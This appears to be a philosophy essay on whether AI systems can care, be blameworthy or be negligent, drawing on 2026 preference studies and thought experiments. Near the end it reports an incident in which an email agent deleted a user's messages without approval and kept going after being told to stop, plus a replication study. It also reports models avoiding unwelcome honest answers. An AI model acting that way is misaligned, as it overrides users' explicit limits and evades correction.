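Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed list is too easy a test of coherence. Someone who would rather save a forest than a museum should be at least as keen to save a larger and healthier forest. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 preserved the right order in only 41.3 per cent of these series. With reasoning on, it managed 58.6 per cent,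 but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini managed 74.3 per cent. The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole series, but the results still count against the idea that larger models are automatically more coherent.

The inconsistencies may have a structure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain this cycle. The researchers found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did, perhaps because models learn from millions of writers with incompatible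 values. On these dilemmas, they estimated one effective ranking for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. If the checker were like DeepSeek-R1, it might put the patient first on one night and the doctor's authority first on the next.

The preferences a model expresses also depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) embedded the same choices in different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Broad rankings mostly stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives elsewhere, changed by a median factor of 2.47. People's choices also shift with wording, so we shouldn't expect models to be perfectly consistent. But if the rate at which a model trades lives more than doubles because it is writing for a different audience, that rate is poor evidence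 of what the model cares about.

All these experiments rely on what models say they would choose, but a person who cares about something will usually act on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the usual method to confirm that seven models had coherent preferences. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. But urging the model to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time.

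The models may not have believed in the sponsor, which would be reasonable. But the promises had some effect, since models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. The quality of their work did not reflect the finer ranking that the forced choices had revealed.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, which avoided the need for pretend rewards. The models favoured shorter tasks when the work was tedious. They preferred questions where a good answer could help a great deal and, less strongly, questions from people who sounded distressed. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features held equal, the measured effect implies that a model would pass over such a question about six times in seven. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences,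 many of which had no obvious source in what developers reward.

One would expect a system that cared about people to show the attraction to helpful answers but not the avoidance of uncomfortable truths, because a good friend will sometimes tell you that your business plan is hopeless. Both would make sense in a system that sought approval. Wang and colleagues claim only to have found dispositions to choose, and leave aside whether models feel anything. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether such measurements identify stable characteristics.

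### Caring with nothing to lose

Many philosophers think that a machine of this kind lacks the capacity to care, however consistently it chooses. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast current AI systems with bacteria. They argue that a bacterium continually adjusts itself to stay alive, so some states of the world are better for it than others, whereas current AI systems only optimise objectives that people have given them. They also argue that these systems can't learn from experience as it happens or revise their basic values, and in this respect resemble people shaped by an oppressive upbringing.

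Some of this seems too strong. The preferences that Wang and colleagues found are hard to describe as programmed objectives. Children also get their first values from other people, and we don't conclude that a six-year-old can't care about her dog. Formosa and colleagues could reply that she will be able to question those values when she is older.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree and list seven capacities that contribute to it: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and acting without outside control. Even a robot vacuum cleaner has some of these. But they acknowledge that people still set most AI systems' goals and leave the systems to work out sub-goals and plans, whereas humans and other animals also change their ultimate goals. They count affect (emotion and feeling)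 and self-regulation by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. These two capacities are roughly what the emotional and judgment-based accounts of caring require.

Bacteria have something at stake, but hardly anyone thinks that they care. This suggests that having a stake isn't enough for caring, though it may still be necessary. Frankfurt observed that caring makes a person vulnerable, because she loses something when harm comes to what she cares about. If the patient dies, it is hard to say what the checker loses, since it moves on to the next prescription. One could answer that caring creates the stake, which needn't exist beforehand. A woman can care about what happens to her grandchildren after her own death, when nothing will be able to hurt her. But the thought of their suffering troubles her now, and critics doubt that anything troubles a machine. This dispute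 is largely about feeling, which also underlies a well-known objection to blaming machines.

Other critics doubt that language models have even the ordinary mental states that caring requires. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that ChatGPT lacks emotions and the typical kinds of belief and desire, so there is no point of view for anyone to take up. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a checker that writes "I was worried about the patient" hasn't said anything true or false, and a model that answers B in a forced-choice test hasn't stated a preference. Their argument is less of a problem for experiments in which the model goes on to do what it chose,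 because researchers can observe a pattern of action without assuming that any words mean anything.

### Companies that speak of care

Businesses have their own reasons to describe machines as caring. In a July 2026 article for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warn of "care-washing", in which kind words disguise products that mainly serve the company. They mention Anthropic's document describing the character it wants Claude to have, which includes genuine care for users' wellbeing. They also worry that caregivers, most of them women, will get even less support if governments and companies see AI as the solution.

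Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues say that AI systems don't care in the human sense, because care is a relationship that needs presence and trust. They assert this more than they argue for it, and a defender of the desire account would disagree. Their main worry, which doesn't depend on this claim, is that once people accept that technology can care, they will gradually expect less of care. Even if the prescription checker does want patients to be safe, it can't sit with a frightened patient at night. A hospital that dismissed its night nurse because the checker supposedly cares would be confusing wanting patients to be safe with being present for them.

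## Can a lack of care make an AI system blameworthy?

Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems are literally blameworthy when they do harm because they have no desire for what is right. Nobody blames a boulder for rolling onto a hiker, though a boulder cares about nothing, but they argue that these AI systems differ in the relevant way because they want some things and not others. Their claim covers only attributability, the sense of responsibility in which conduct reveals something bad about the agent.

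### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives a taxi, and at work he cares only about making as much money as he can. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't get around the man, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is around, so Travis drives over him.

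Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is to maximise profit. It has learned about traffic rules and regularly monitors its passengers and surroundings. It detects a man lying in its lane. It infers that driving over him is the most efficient way to pursue its goal and that nobody will find out, so it drives over him.

Travis is plainly ruthless, and what makes him so seems to be his indifference to the man's life. Tesber appears just as indifferent. Anyone who blames only Travis has to find a relevant difference, and the obvious candidate is that Travis literally doesn't care, while saying so of Tesber is a metaphor. Altehenger and colleagues try to rule this out with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

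1. An agent is blameworthy, in the attributability sense, for conduct that is explained by its lack of an intrinsic desire for the right or the good.
2. Some AI systems that exist now, or soon will, can have intrinsic desires.
3. Such a system can lack an intrinsic desire for the right or the good, such as a desire not to kill people.
4. That lack can explain the harm the system does.
5. So some AI systems can be blameworthy, in the attributability sense, for what they do.

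Even if Tesber is blameworthy, its designers may be too. The conclusion also doesn't obviously extend to negligence, because both drivers detect the man. A taxi that never detected him would need a separate argument. The second step depends on the theories of desire compared earlier, and the third is easy to grant, since Tesber wants only profit when it is on the road. The definition of blameworthiness in the first step and the explanation in the fourth still need examining.

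### Arpaly and Schroeder's definition

The first step comes from Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire*. They define a person as blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that it manifests either ill will, which is an intrinsic desire for what is wrong or bad, or a lack of good will, which is an absence of intrinsic desires for what is right or good. Travis has nothing against the man in the road, so his fault is a lack of good will.

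The right or good can be complete or partial. The complete right is whatever we should pursue according to the correct moral theory. If that theory were act utilitarianism, a desire for the complete right would be a desire to maximise happiness. The partial right includes anything we have some moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or not killing people. Arpaly and Schroeder add that the person must conceive of the right or good correctly. A man who wants only to obey his guru doesn't thereby desire what is right, even if he believes that morality consists only of obedience.

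An action manifests a desire, or the lack of one, only if the agent's desires make sense of it. Roughly, an action makes sense if it can be expected to satisfy the agent's intrinsic desires better than the alternatives. Suppose turning back would cost Tesber £15 and it gives the man's life no weight. Driving over him is then £15 better than turning back. If Tesber valued his life at £10, it would still drive over him, because doing so would be £5 better. Strictly speaking, then, the lack of a strong enough desire not to kill explains the killing, and a taxi with a little concern for pedestrians can still be blameworthy for having too little.

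The definition also allows machines to be praiseworthy. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a healthcare robot that acts on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering, which would show partial good will. A combat drone that wanted only to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would show ill will.

### How a missing desire can explain an act

For any harm, many absent things would have prevented it had they been present. Crops that fail in a drought would have survived if the rains had come, or if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth. Of these two absences, only the lack of rain is a sensible explanation of why the crops failed.

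Arpaly and Schroeder, who give this example, conclude that the missing thing must make a difference in nearby possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and it is nearby if little would have had to be different. A world where the rains came is nearby, unlike one where the aliens came. Similarly, James Woodward holds that a man's failure to give a woman a drug causes her death only if there was a serious possibility that he would give it to her and she would survive. So a ward nurse's failure to give a patient an antibiotic can explain the patient's death, but the same failure by a stranger in another country cannot.

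The fourth step therefore holds only if there are nearby worlds in which Tesber has an intrinsic desire not to kill people, and if it stops or turns back in those worlds. The second condition seems to be met. For the first, Altehenger and colleagues suggest that a programmer could have given Tesber the desire, if its design was flexible enough, or that Tesber could have learned it in a suitable environment.

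Altehenger and colleagues respond to the objection that their account makes too many creatures blameworthy, including pigs and rattlesnakes. They argue that biology prevents dogs and toddlers from acquiring a desire as sophisticated as the desire not to kill people, so there are no nearby worlds in which they have it. If a toddler pushes his baby sister into a pond, the absence of that desire doesn't explain what he did, and he is not blameworthy for it.

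### Is it enough that a machine is easy to reprogram?

People usually treat engineers' ability to rewrite a machine as a reason to blame the engineers. Here it is part of the reason for blaming the machine itself but not a toddler, and it is doubtful that this ability can justify treating the two differently.

Whether the toddler is exempt from blame depends on which missing desire we choose. A two-year-old may be unable to want people not to die, because she has little idea of death, but she can want her brother not to be in pain. If she bites him, there are surely nearby worlds in which she wants this more strongly and doesn't bite. She then seems blameworthy for the bite, and so does a dog that bites but could have become gentler with better training. Altehenger and colleagues have a second reply. They would not be very troubled if some children and animals turned out to be blameworthy,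 because attributability is a mild form of blame. A mother who thinks "that was unkind" is not proposing to punish anyone. This reply is reasonable, but it removes the contrast between toddlers and machines.

The condition could also excuse the most indifferent agents. Suppose the manufacturer etches Tesber's goal into a chip that nobody can alter, and no experience could give the taxi a different goal. Worlds in which Tesber values pedestrians are then remote, so under the condition it is no longer blameworthy, even though it drives over the man for the same reason as before. There may be human cases like this. Altehenger and colleagues note that Travis might be a psychopath, and answer that several philosophers think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But if a psychopath's indifference were inborn and incurable, a world in which he cared might be nearly as remote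 as one in which a dog had moral principles. They could reply that such a world is still near enough, but they would then need to specify how near a world has to be.

It is also unclear whether a reprogrammed Tesber would still be Tesber. Even if a family could easily have bought a gentler dog, that doesn't mean the dog they bought could easily have been gentle. We can imagine Travis with a better upbringing and still think of him as Travis, because much else about him would be the same. If engineers replaced a taxi's only goal, less of it would stay the same. A language model avoids this difficulty because adding one sentence to its instructions can change what it pursues, and no one would think it had become a different model. But then its missing desire looks much like a missing instruction, and whoever wrote the prompt seems responsible for the lapse.

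The nearby-worlds condition is better suited to showing that the missing desire was part of why the man died than to showing that Tesber is to blame. An ordinary car without automatic brakes may hit a pedestrian because it lacks a sensor that the manufacturer could easily have fitted, but that doesn't make the car ruthless. Tesber differs from that car because it supposedly already has desires and acts on them after taking the man into account. So the argument rests mainly on the claim that machines have desires. Someone who doubts this can accept all the claims about nearby worlds and still deny that Tesber is to blame. The condition is still useful in practice, because researchers can add the missing concern to a system and see whether it then acts differently.

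### Agents with a designed character

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values would not be enough to make robots responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent acquired its character. Sceptics often name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant robots these capacities for the sake of argument, so that their objection would still apply after almost any advance in engineering.

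They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now loves working all day and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

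According to Mele, a value is not authentically a person's own if it is compelled, meaning that she can't get rid of it and did not bring this about herself. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are always in this position, because engineers give them their basic motives. Machine learning doesn't change this, because a robot must already have an aim, such as maximising a reward function, before it can learn anything, and it can't choose or get rid of that first aim. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but then sickens of the bloodshed, questions his aims and becomes a peace activist.

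One reply is that genes and upbringing programme people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that manipulation undermines autonomy and determination in general doesn't. But they also accept that a compelled value needn't come from another agent, which makes it harder to separate robots from people. Babies are born wanting warmth and company, and no one can decide to stop minding pain. The mercenary's change of heart presumably drew on a horror of suffering that he never chose. If unchosen starting motives take away a robot's responsibility, they seem to take away his too. Hakli and Mäkelä describe their aim as diagnostic. They want to find support for the common intuition that robots aren't responsible in the way humans are, and they don't claim to have settled the matter.

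Altehenger and colleagues respond to a later version of the argument, which appears in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They point out that philosophers who discuss manipulation usually want to know whether a manipulated person deserves to suffer for what he did, which is not a question about attributability. They add that whether Travis is ruthless doesn't depend on how he became that way. If he had a terrible childhood, or evil neuroscientists altered his brain, it might be unfair to punish him, but driving over a man to save time would still be ruthless.

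This reply is convincing if the neuroscientists did their work long ago. If they did it that afternoon, Travis's wife could fairly protest that he isn't like that, seemingly because he had a different character earlier that day. Beth also had values of her own before she was brainwashed, but Tesber had none to lose, so its design is more like being born with a certain temperament than like Beth's brainwashing.

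Philosophers of free will have long discussed "design cases", in which an imaginary agent seems not to be responsible because someone designed it. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, applies the standard replies to AI and concludes that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Some replies constrain how engineers could build such an agent much more severely than others. Someone who thinks only an agent's present character matters will presumably ask little about its origins, while someone who thinks its history matters may require that it had a real chance to revise the values it was given.

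### Blame without feeling

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are rather like zombies in the tasks where they replace people. Suppose someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie may step back, but since it has never felt pain, it is doubtful that it is responding to the reason she gave. In Véliz's view, an AI system that feels nothing can have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. It can't be blameworthy, on this view, because it can't act from good will or ill will.

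That description fits Tesber, which has one item on its list. Altehenger and colleagues reject the view that desire or quality of will requires sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, but they don't examine Véliz's argument in detail, and it may be a bigger problem for their account than they expect. On that account, Tesber is blameworthy only if it could easily have wanted not to kill people, with a correct understanding of what that involves. If Véliz is right that nobody can understand harm without having felt any, an unfeeling taxi could not easily have had that desire. A programmer could only have given it a rule against hitting human-shaped objects. Tesber would then be exempt from blame for the same reason as the toddler.

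One reply is that the relevant understanding need not come from experience. Véliz accepts that a person who has never given birth can understand the pain of childbirth well enough to want to relieve it, and requires only some experience of pleasure and pain. A very rich knowledge of what injuries do to people's lives might also be enough for wanting to prevent them. Still, Travis appals us partly because he knows what pain is and drives on anyway, which is not true of Tesber.

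Some of Véliz's other evidence is out of date. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and gave the example of programs that help for-profit colleges find poor and vulnerable people to sell nearly worthless degrees to. Such a program never wonders whether this is right and can't quit for a more ethical job. Véliz also thought that programmed rules would always be poor substitutes for moral judgment, since a robot told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Current language models have no difficulty with the vaccination case and often decline harmful tasks, giving moral reasons. In the hacking exercises, clues that an attack was unauthorised also made one Claude model less likely to go ahead. Véliz could say that these clues are only further inputs and not reasons that matter to the model. That may be true, but we can no longer infer it from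 how the systems behave.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues, by contrast, that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. Semler still concludes that existing AI systems are not moral agents. The thesis argues that language models and reinforcement learning systems have no mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and that they also lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. This contradicts the second step of the argument about Tesber for existing machines, but leaves open the possibility that future ones could be blameworthy.

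Semler also distinguishes agents that can act wrongly from agents that can be responsible for doing so. If Tesber were only the first kind of agent, killing the man would be wrong and not just unfortunate, but nobody could hold Tesber responsible for it.

### Does a model own what it produces?

Unlike Tesber, language models act by producing text, which raises a further doubt about them. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a responsible agent must be able to regard its actions as its own and treat them as commitments. A woman who promises to repay a loan understands what she has committed to and can later recognise that she has failed to do it. Keshet thinks this requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself. In Keshet's view, a language model's outputs are like a thermometer's reading, which means something only to the people who read it. If the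 reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken.

The "sampling" in Keshet's title is the random selection of each next token (a word or part of a word) according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives a 70 per cent probability to a token that submits a form and 30 per cent to one that cancels it, the model will cancel in about three runs out of ten, but it would be a mistake to say that it reconsidered in those runs.

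Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this doesn't show that models never choose. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which doesn't seem to make the model any more or less of an agent. Whether the model chose depends on why the probabilities were 70 and 30. Keshet says they reflect statistical patterns in language, not reasons, because training consists of predicting the next token in human writing and involves no sampling. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which does use a model's own outputs. Reinforcement learning may not turn those outputs into commitments, but it makes the probabilities reflect what graders favoured as well as how people write.

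Keshet also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but they can usually be held to what they said before. A model with no record of the first conversation can't be, though this difference depends partly on how developers set up its memory.

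The argument about Tesber would still hold even if models owned nothing they produce, because attributability doesn't require ownership. Many cruel people have never thought of their cruelty as something they stand for. Keshet's claim about meaning is a greater threat, because the second step fails if a machine's desires exist only in people's interpretations of it. Functionalists reply that a state is a desire if it plays the right part in causing behaviour. Keshet denies that this is enough to make the state meaningful to the system, which returns to the old dispute about what mental states are.

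### Corporations and demands for answers

Other philosophers argue that AI systems can be responsible without relying on desire-based quality of will. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from corporations, which many people already treat as responsible for what they do. According to List, an intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on these representations. Social scientists can't explain what firms and governments do without treating them as agents of this kind. List argues that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Much the same reasoning applies to robots and other AI systems.

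Moral responsibility requires more than being an intentional agent. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) summarises three requirements from the philosopher Philip Pettit: the agent must face choices that can do harm or good, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. A chemical company can meet these requirements if its policies and committees allow it to compare the harm of dumping waste in a river with the cost of treating it. List tentatively concludes that AI systems could also be responsible moral agents under certain conditions.

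List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to be moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. A published comment, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the first option is too demanding and that the second works only where there are already independent grounds for holding a group responsible.

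Courtenage doesn't think the comparison with corporations succeeds. Founders design a company and engineers design a machine, and in both cases the design resembles covert manipulation. But a company acts through human members who can make free choices. Its directors can read the founders' charter and vote to stop polluting the river, whereas Tesber has no directors who could do so. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that it would be unfair to hold even corporations responsible in their own right, because their members always remain in control.

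Courtenage makes an exception for machines whose design is so abstract and high-level that it leaves them enough freedom. Language models might come close to this. No one specified their preferences one by one, and Wang and colleagues found that many of those preferences had no obvious source in what developers reward. But even if nobody intended a preference, the model may not be free to change it.

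In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) uses the senses of responsibility that Watson and Shoemaker distinguished to look for ways people might hold machines responsible. He concedes that the result will differ from the fuller responsibility we ascribe to people. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Tigard argues in another paper from the same year that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense. Answerability fits language models better than taxis that can't talk, because people can at least ask a language model why it did something. But unless its answer reflects what led it to act, asking might only help people investigate what went wrong, without showing that the model is answerable.

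### Ruthless, but not punishable

These arguments concern different kinds of responsibility, so some that appear to conflict could be correct together.

| Argument | Conclusion about AI | Sense of responsibility it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Altehenger and colleagues | Some systems can be blameworthy | Attributability only |
| Tigard | People can demand answers from AI systems | Answerability |
| List | Some systems could be responsible as corporations are | Accountability, if the system can also reason about norms |
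| Hakli and Mäkelä | A designed character undermines responsibility | Strongest against accountability; weak against attributability |
| Véliz | Nothing without feelings is a moral agent | Against all three, and most convincing against accountability |
| Keshet | Language models own no commitments | Against answerability and accountability; against attributability only if models also have no real desires |
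| Semler | Existing systems are not moral agents, though future ones could be | Against all three for now, and against none in principle |

Véliz remarks that locking a robot in a cell would be mere show, because losing its freedom is no punishment for something that doesn't value freedom. Altehenger and colleagues can agree, because they think blaming Tesber consists in judging it ruthless and disapproving of what it did, without anger. They say explicitly that attributability does not license punishment or other adverse treatment. Their argument about Tesber therefore doesn't help if the problem with autonomous machines is that there is nobody to punish when they kill someone.

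A critic might object that blame this thin is only grading, as when someone calls a knife blunt. Altehenger and colleagues would answer that "ruthless" is a moral criticism in a way that "blunt" is not, and that we sometimes blame people in this cool way too, for instance when we attribute a strike to the greed of drivers we have never met. Some readers may still find it absurd to blame a taxi at all. They reply that if the conclusion is false, then either Arpaly and Schroeder are wrong about blame or some very influential theories of desire are wrong, which would be worth knowing.

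The argument works only if the three senses of responsibility are separate. If Angela Smith is right that they are one, any blameworthy agent must also be able to answer for what it did. Altehenger and colleagues admit that combining their account with such a view would have implausible results. Someone who agrees with Smith will probably conclude that Tesber was never blameworthy, rather than demand explanations from it.

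## Can an AI system be negligent, or does it only malfunction?

Unlike Tesber, a self-driving taxi that never detected the man in its lane might have been careless, or one of its parts might have failed, as brakes do. Most people would assume that a part had failed, because machines usually do harm that way. This assumption is less clearly true of AI agents.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, connected an AI agent to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through a person's own accounts. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete but added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In her real inbox the agent began deleting emails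 without asking, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that it continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue said she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" (Goldman, 2026).

Anyone who calls the agent negligent has to show that:

1. it was under some standard of care;
2. it could have noticed the risk it was creating;
3. it did not notice;
4. the failure was the agent's own, and not just a fault in one of its parts.

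If the agent noticed the risk and went ahead, it was reckless. If the failure wasn't its own, it malfunctioned.

### What standard could a machine be under?

American law gives AI systems no duties. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that an AI system is legally property, so, like a dog, it can't be sued. This legal status doesn't settle whether it can fall short of a moral standard or an instruction.

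Standards apply in a weak sense to anything useful. A knife ought to be sharp, but a blunt knife hasn't broken a rule, because it can't follow one. Yue's agent had followed her instruction in the test inbox, so it could at least use the instruction to guide its actions. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws, since these agents will be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Such an agent could follow legal rules too, even if only its owner had a legal duty to obey them.

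It is harder to say how demanding the standard should be. Courts usually compare a defendant with a reasonable person. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man stacked his hay so badly that it caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. This standard is sometimes too high for AI systems, since many models struggle to count objects in a picture that a child could count. It is also sometimes too low. We would forgive a person who forgot an instruction after reading thousands of emails, but a program can store the instruction and reread it before every deletion.

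A competent professional may be a better comparison when an AI agent does professional work. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a hospital gives a nurse's work to a machine, its patients are still entitled to a nurse's standard of care. This standard is fair to the patients, but it mainly establishes what the hospital owes them. A medical student who had to operate alone would fall short of a surgeon's standard without being careless.

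One could instead compare the system with a reasonable machine, meaning one with similar abilities that takes the precautions available to it. The average machine would be the wrong standard, because if every agent on the market deleted emails without asking, that standard would excuse them all. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

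The professional standard seems right for deciding whether the work met due care, since the person harmed has the same interests whether a human or an AI system does the work. The "reasonable machine" standard is better for deciding whether the system is to blame, because it is based on what the system could do.

### Why one success proves so little

The fact that Yue's agent waited for permission in the test inbox doesn't show that it could have waited in the real one. The real inbox was much larger, and an agent that can wait for permission when handling a small inbox may not be able to do so with a much larger one.

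Luck is another reason for caution, because a single success or failure doesn't prove that an agent has or lacks an ability. A beginner at golf may hole a long putt once without being able to do it. J. L. Austin described a golfer who tries to hole a very short putt in fine conditions, misses, and is annoyed because he could have holed it. Austin thought that human abilities sometimes fail like this for no particular reason. To judge whether an agent could have succeeded where it failed, we need to know how often it succeeds in similar conditions.

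Google researchers have measured something close to this in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, each starting with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every family. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

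Occasional lapses on questions a model can normally answer could explain much of the fall. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, has about an 89 per cent chance (0.97⁴) of being right four times running. But a model that always failed the same 3 per cent of questions could produce a similar result. If those questions fell in different families, about 12 per cent of the families would contain a failure. The first model has an ability that it sometimes fails to use, while the second may lack the ability to answer those particular questions.

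The kind of question a model gets wrong is another clue. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with these than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models lack a capability or fail to use it consistently, but they don't discuss negligence, so the interpretation here extends their results. If a model gets a word puzzle right when it reasons for longer, it had an ability it wasn't using, and its mistake resembles that of a cook who only needed reminding of a friend's allergy. If more reasoning doesn't help it count the mugs, it probably can't see them well enough.

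*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, supports this reading. In an earlier round of testing, all the models failed the same 61.8 per cent of the counting questions. Shared failures are better evidence of a common limit than mistakes that only one model makes. A system that miscounts the tablets in a photograph may therefore be no more negligent than a colour-blind man who misreads a chart. But a colour-blind man who knows about his condition can ask someone else to read the chart. If the system could have recognised that it was unreliable at counting, it might be negligent to give a confident number instead of asking for help.

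### How easily could it have found out?

Being able to notice a risk also depends on how hard it is to discover. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers a way to measure this for companies, which courts often say "ought to have known" something. A method of finding out scores higher the faster and more reliable it is:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + time taken / reference time)

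A company counts as knowing a fact if its best available method scores above a threshold, which depends on what is at stake.

The same formula could apply to an agent. Suppose the reference time is 60 seconds, and Yue's agent could have looked up her original message in 5 seconds with a 2 per cent chance of error. The score is 0.98 / (1 + 5/60), or about 0.90. If the agent had needed to search old backups for ten minutes, with the same chance of error, the score would be about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.8, we could say that the agent ought to have known about the instruction in the first case but not in the second.

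The score doesn't measure whether the agent had any reason to look. A person who has completely forgotten a promise could often find it in her diary within seconds, but nothing prompts her to open the diary. To call the agent negligent, we would need a cue that should have made it check. Being about to delete hundreds of a person's emails seems a fairly good cue.

### When has a model failed to notice something?

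Nate, the driver who reversed into a child, may never have looked in his mirror. A language model can't fail to look at its input in this way, because it processes all of it to produce each word. If the model acts as if a warning in its input weren't there, it has still processed the warning, but the warning had too little influence. This is closer to what King describes as a risk that registers and gets suppressed than to pure inadvertence.

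King takes suppression as a sign that someone gave a risk too low a priority, but that inference is much weaker for a language model. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites earlier research in which models underused information in the middle of a long input. A warning may have little influence because of its position in the text, and moving it to the end might restore its influence without changing the model's priorities.

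Even if Yue's instruction had some influence on the agent, the agent noticed the risk only if it connected the instruction with what it was about to do. If it wrote "she wanted to approve these first" in its log just before deleting the emails, it would look reckless. Without such an entry, it might have been negligent, though models don't write down everything that affects what they do.

### A broken part or a careless agent?

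Suppose one driver crashes because he has his first seizure, and another crashes because he is daydreaming. We excuse the first driver because the seizure prevented him from responding to anything on the road. The daydreamer would probably have braked if his passenger had shouted.

This suggests a rough test for machines. If a better reason, such as a reminder or a clear statement of what was at stake, would have corrected the mistake, the system could respond to reasons but didn't use that ability well. If only a repair would have corrected it, such as replacing a cracked camera lens, the system malfunctioned.

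The test can classify some familiar AI failures, though not always neatly. Yue blamed her agent's conduct on compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a task runs too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. She said the summary left out her instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on her case. Researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to, and at first it complied. After compaction, the summary left out the restriction and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

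An agent can't respond to an instruction that was lost when its context was rewritten. An instruction can also stay in the input but lose its influence as the conversation grows. *Governance Decay* separates these two mechanisms, and only the second resembles human inattention, as when an assistant forgets to read a note on her desk.

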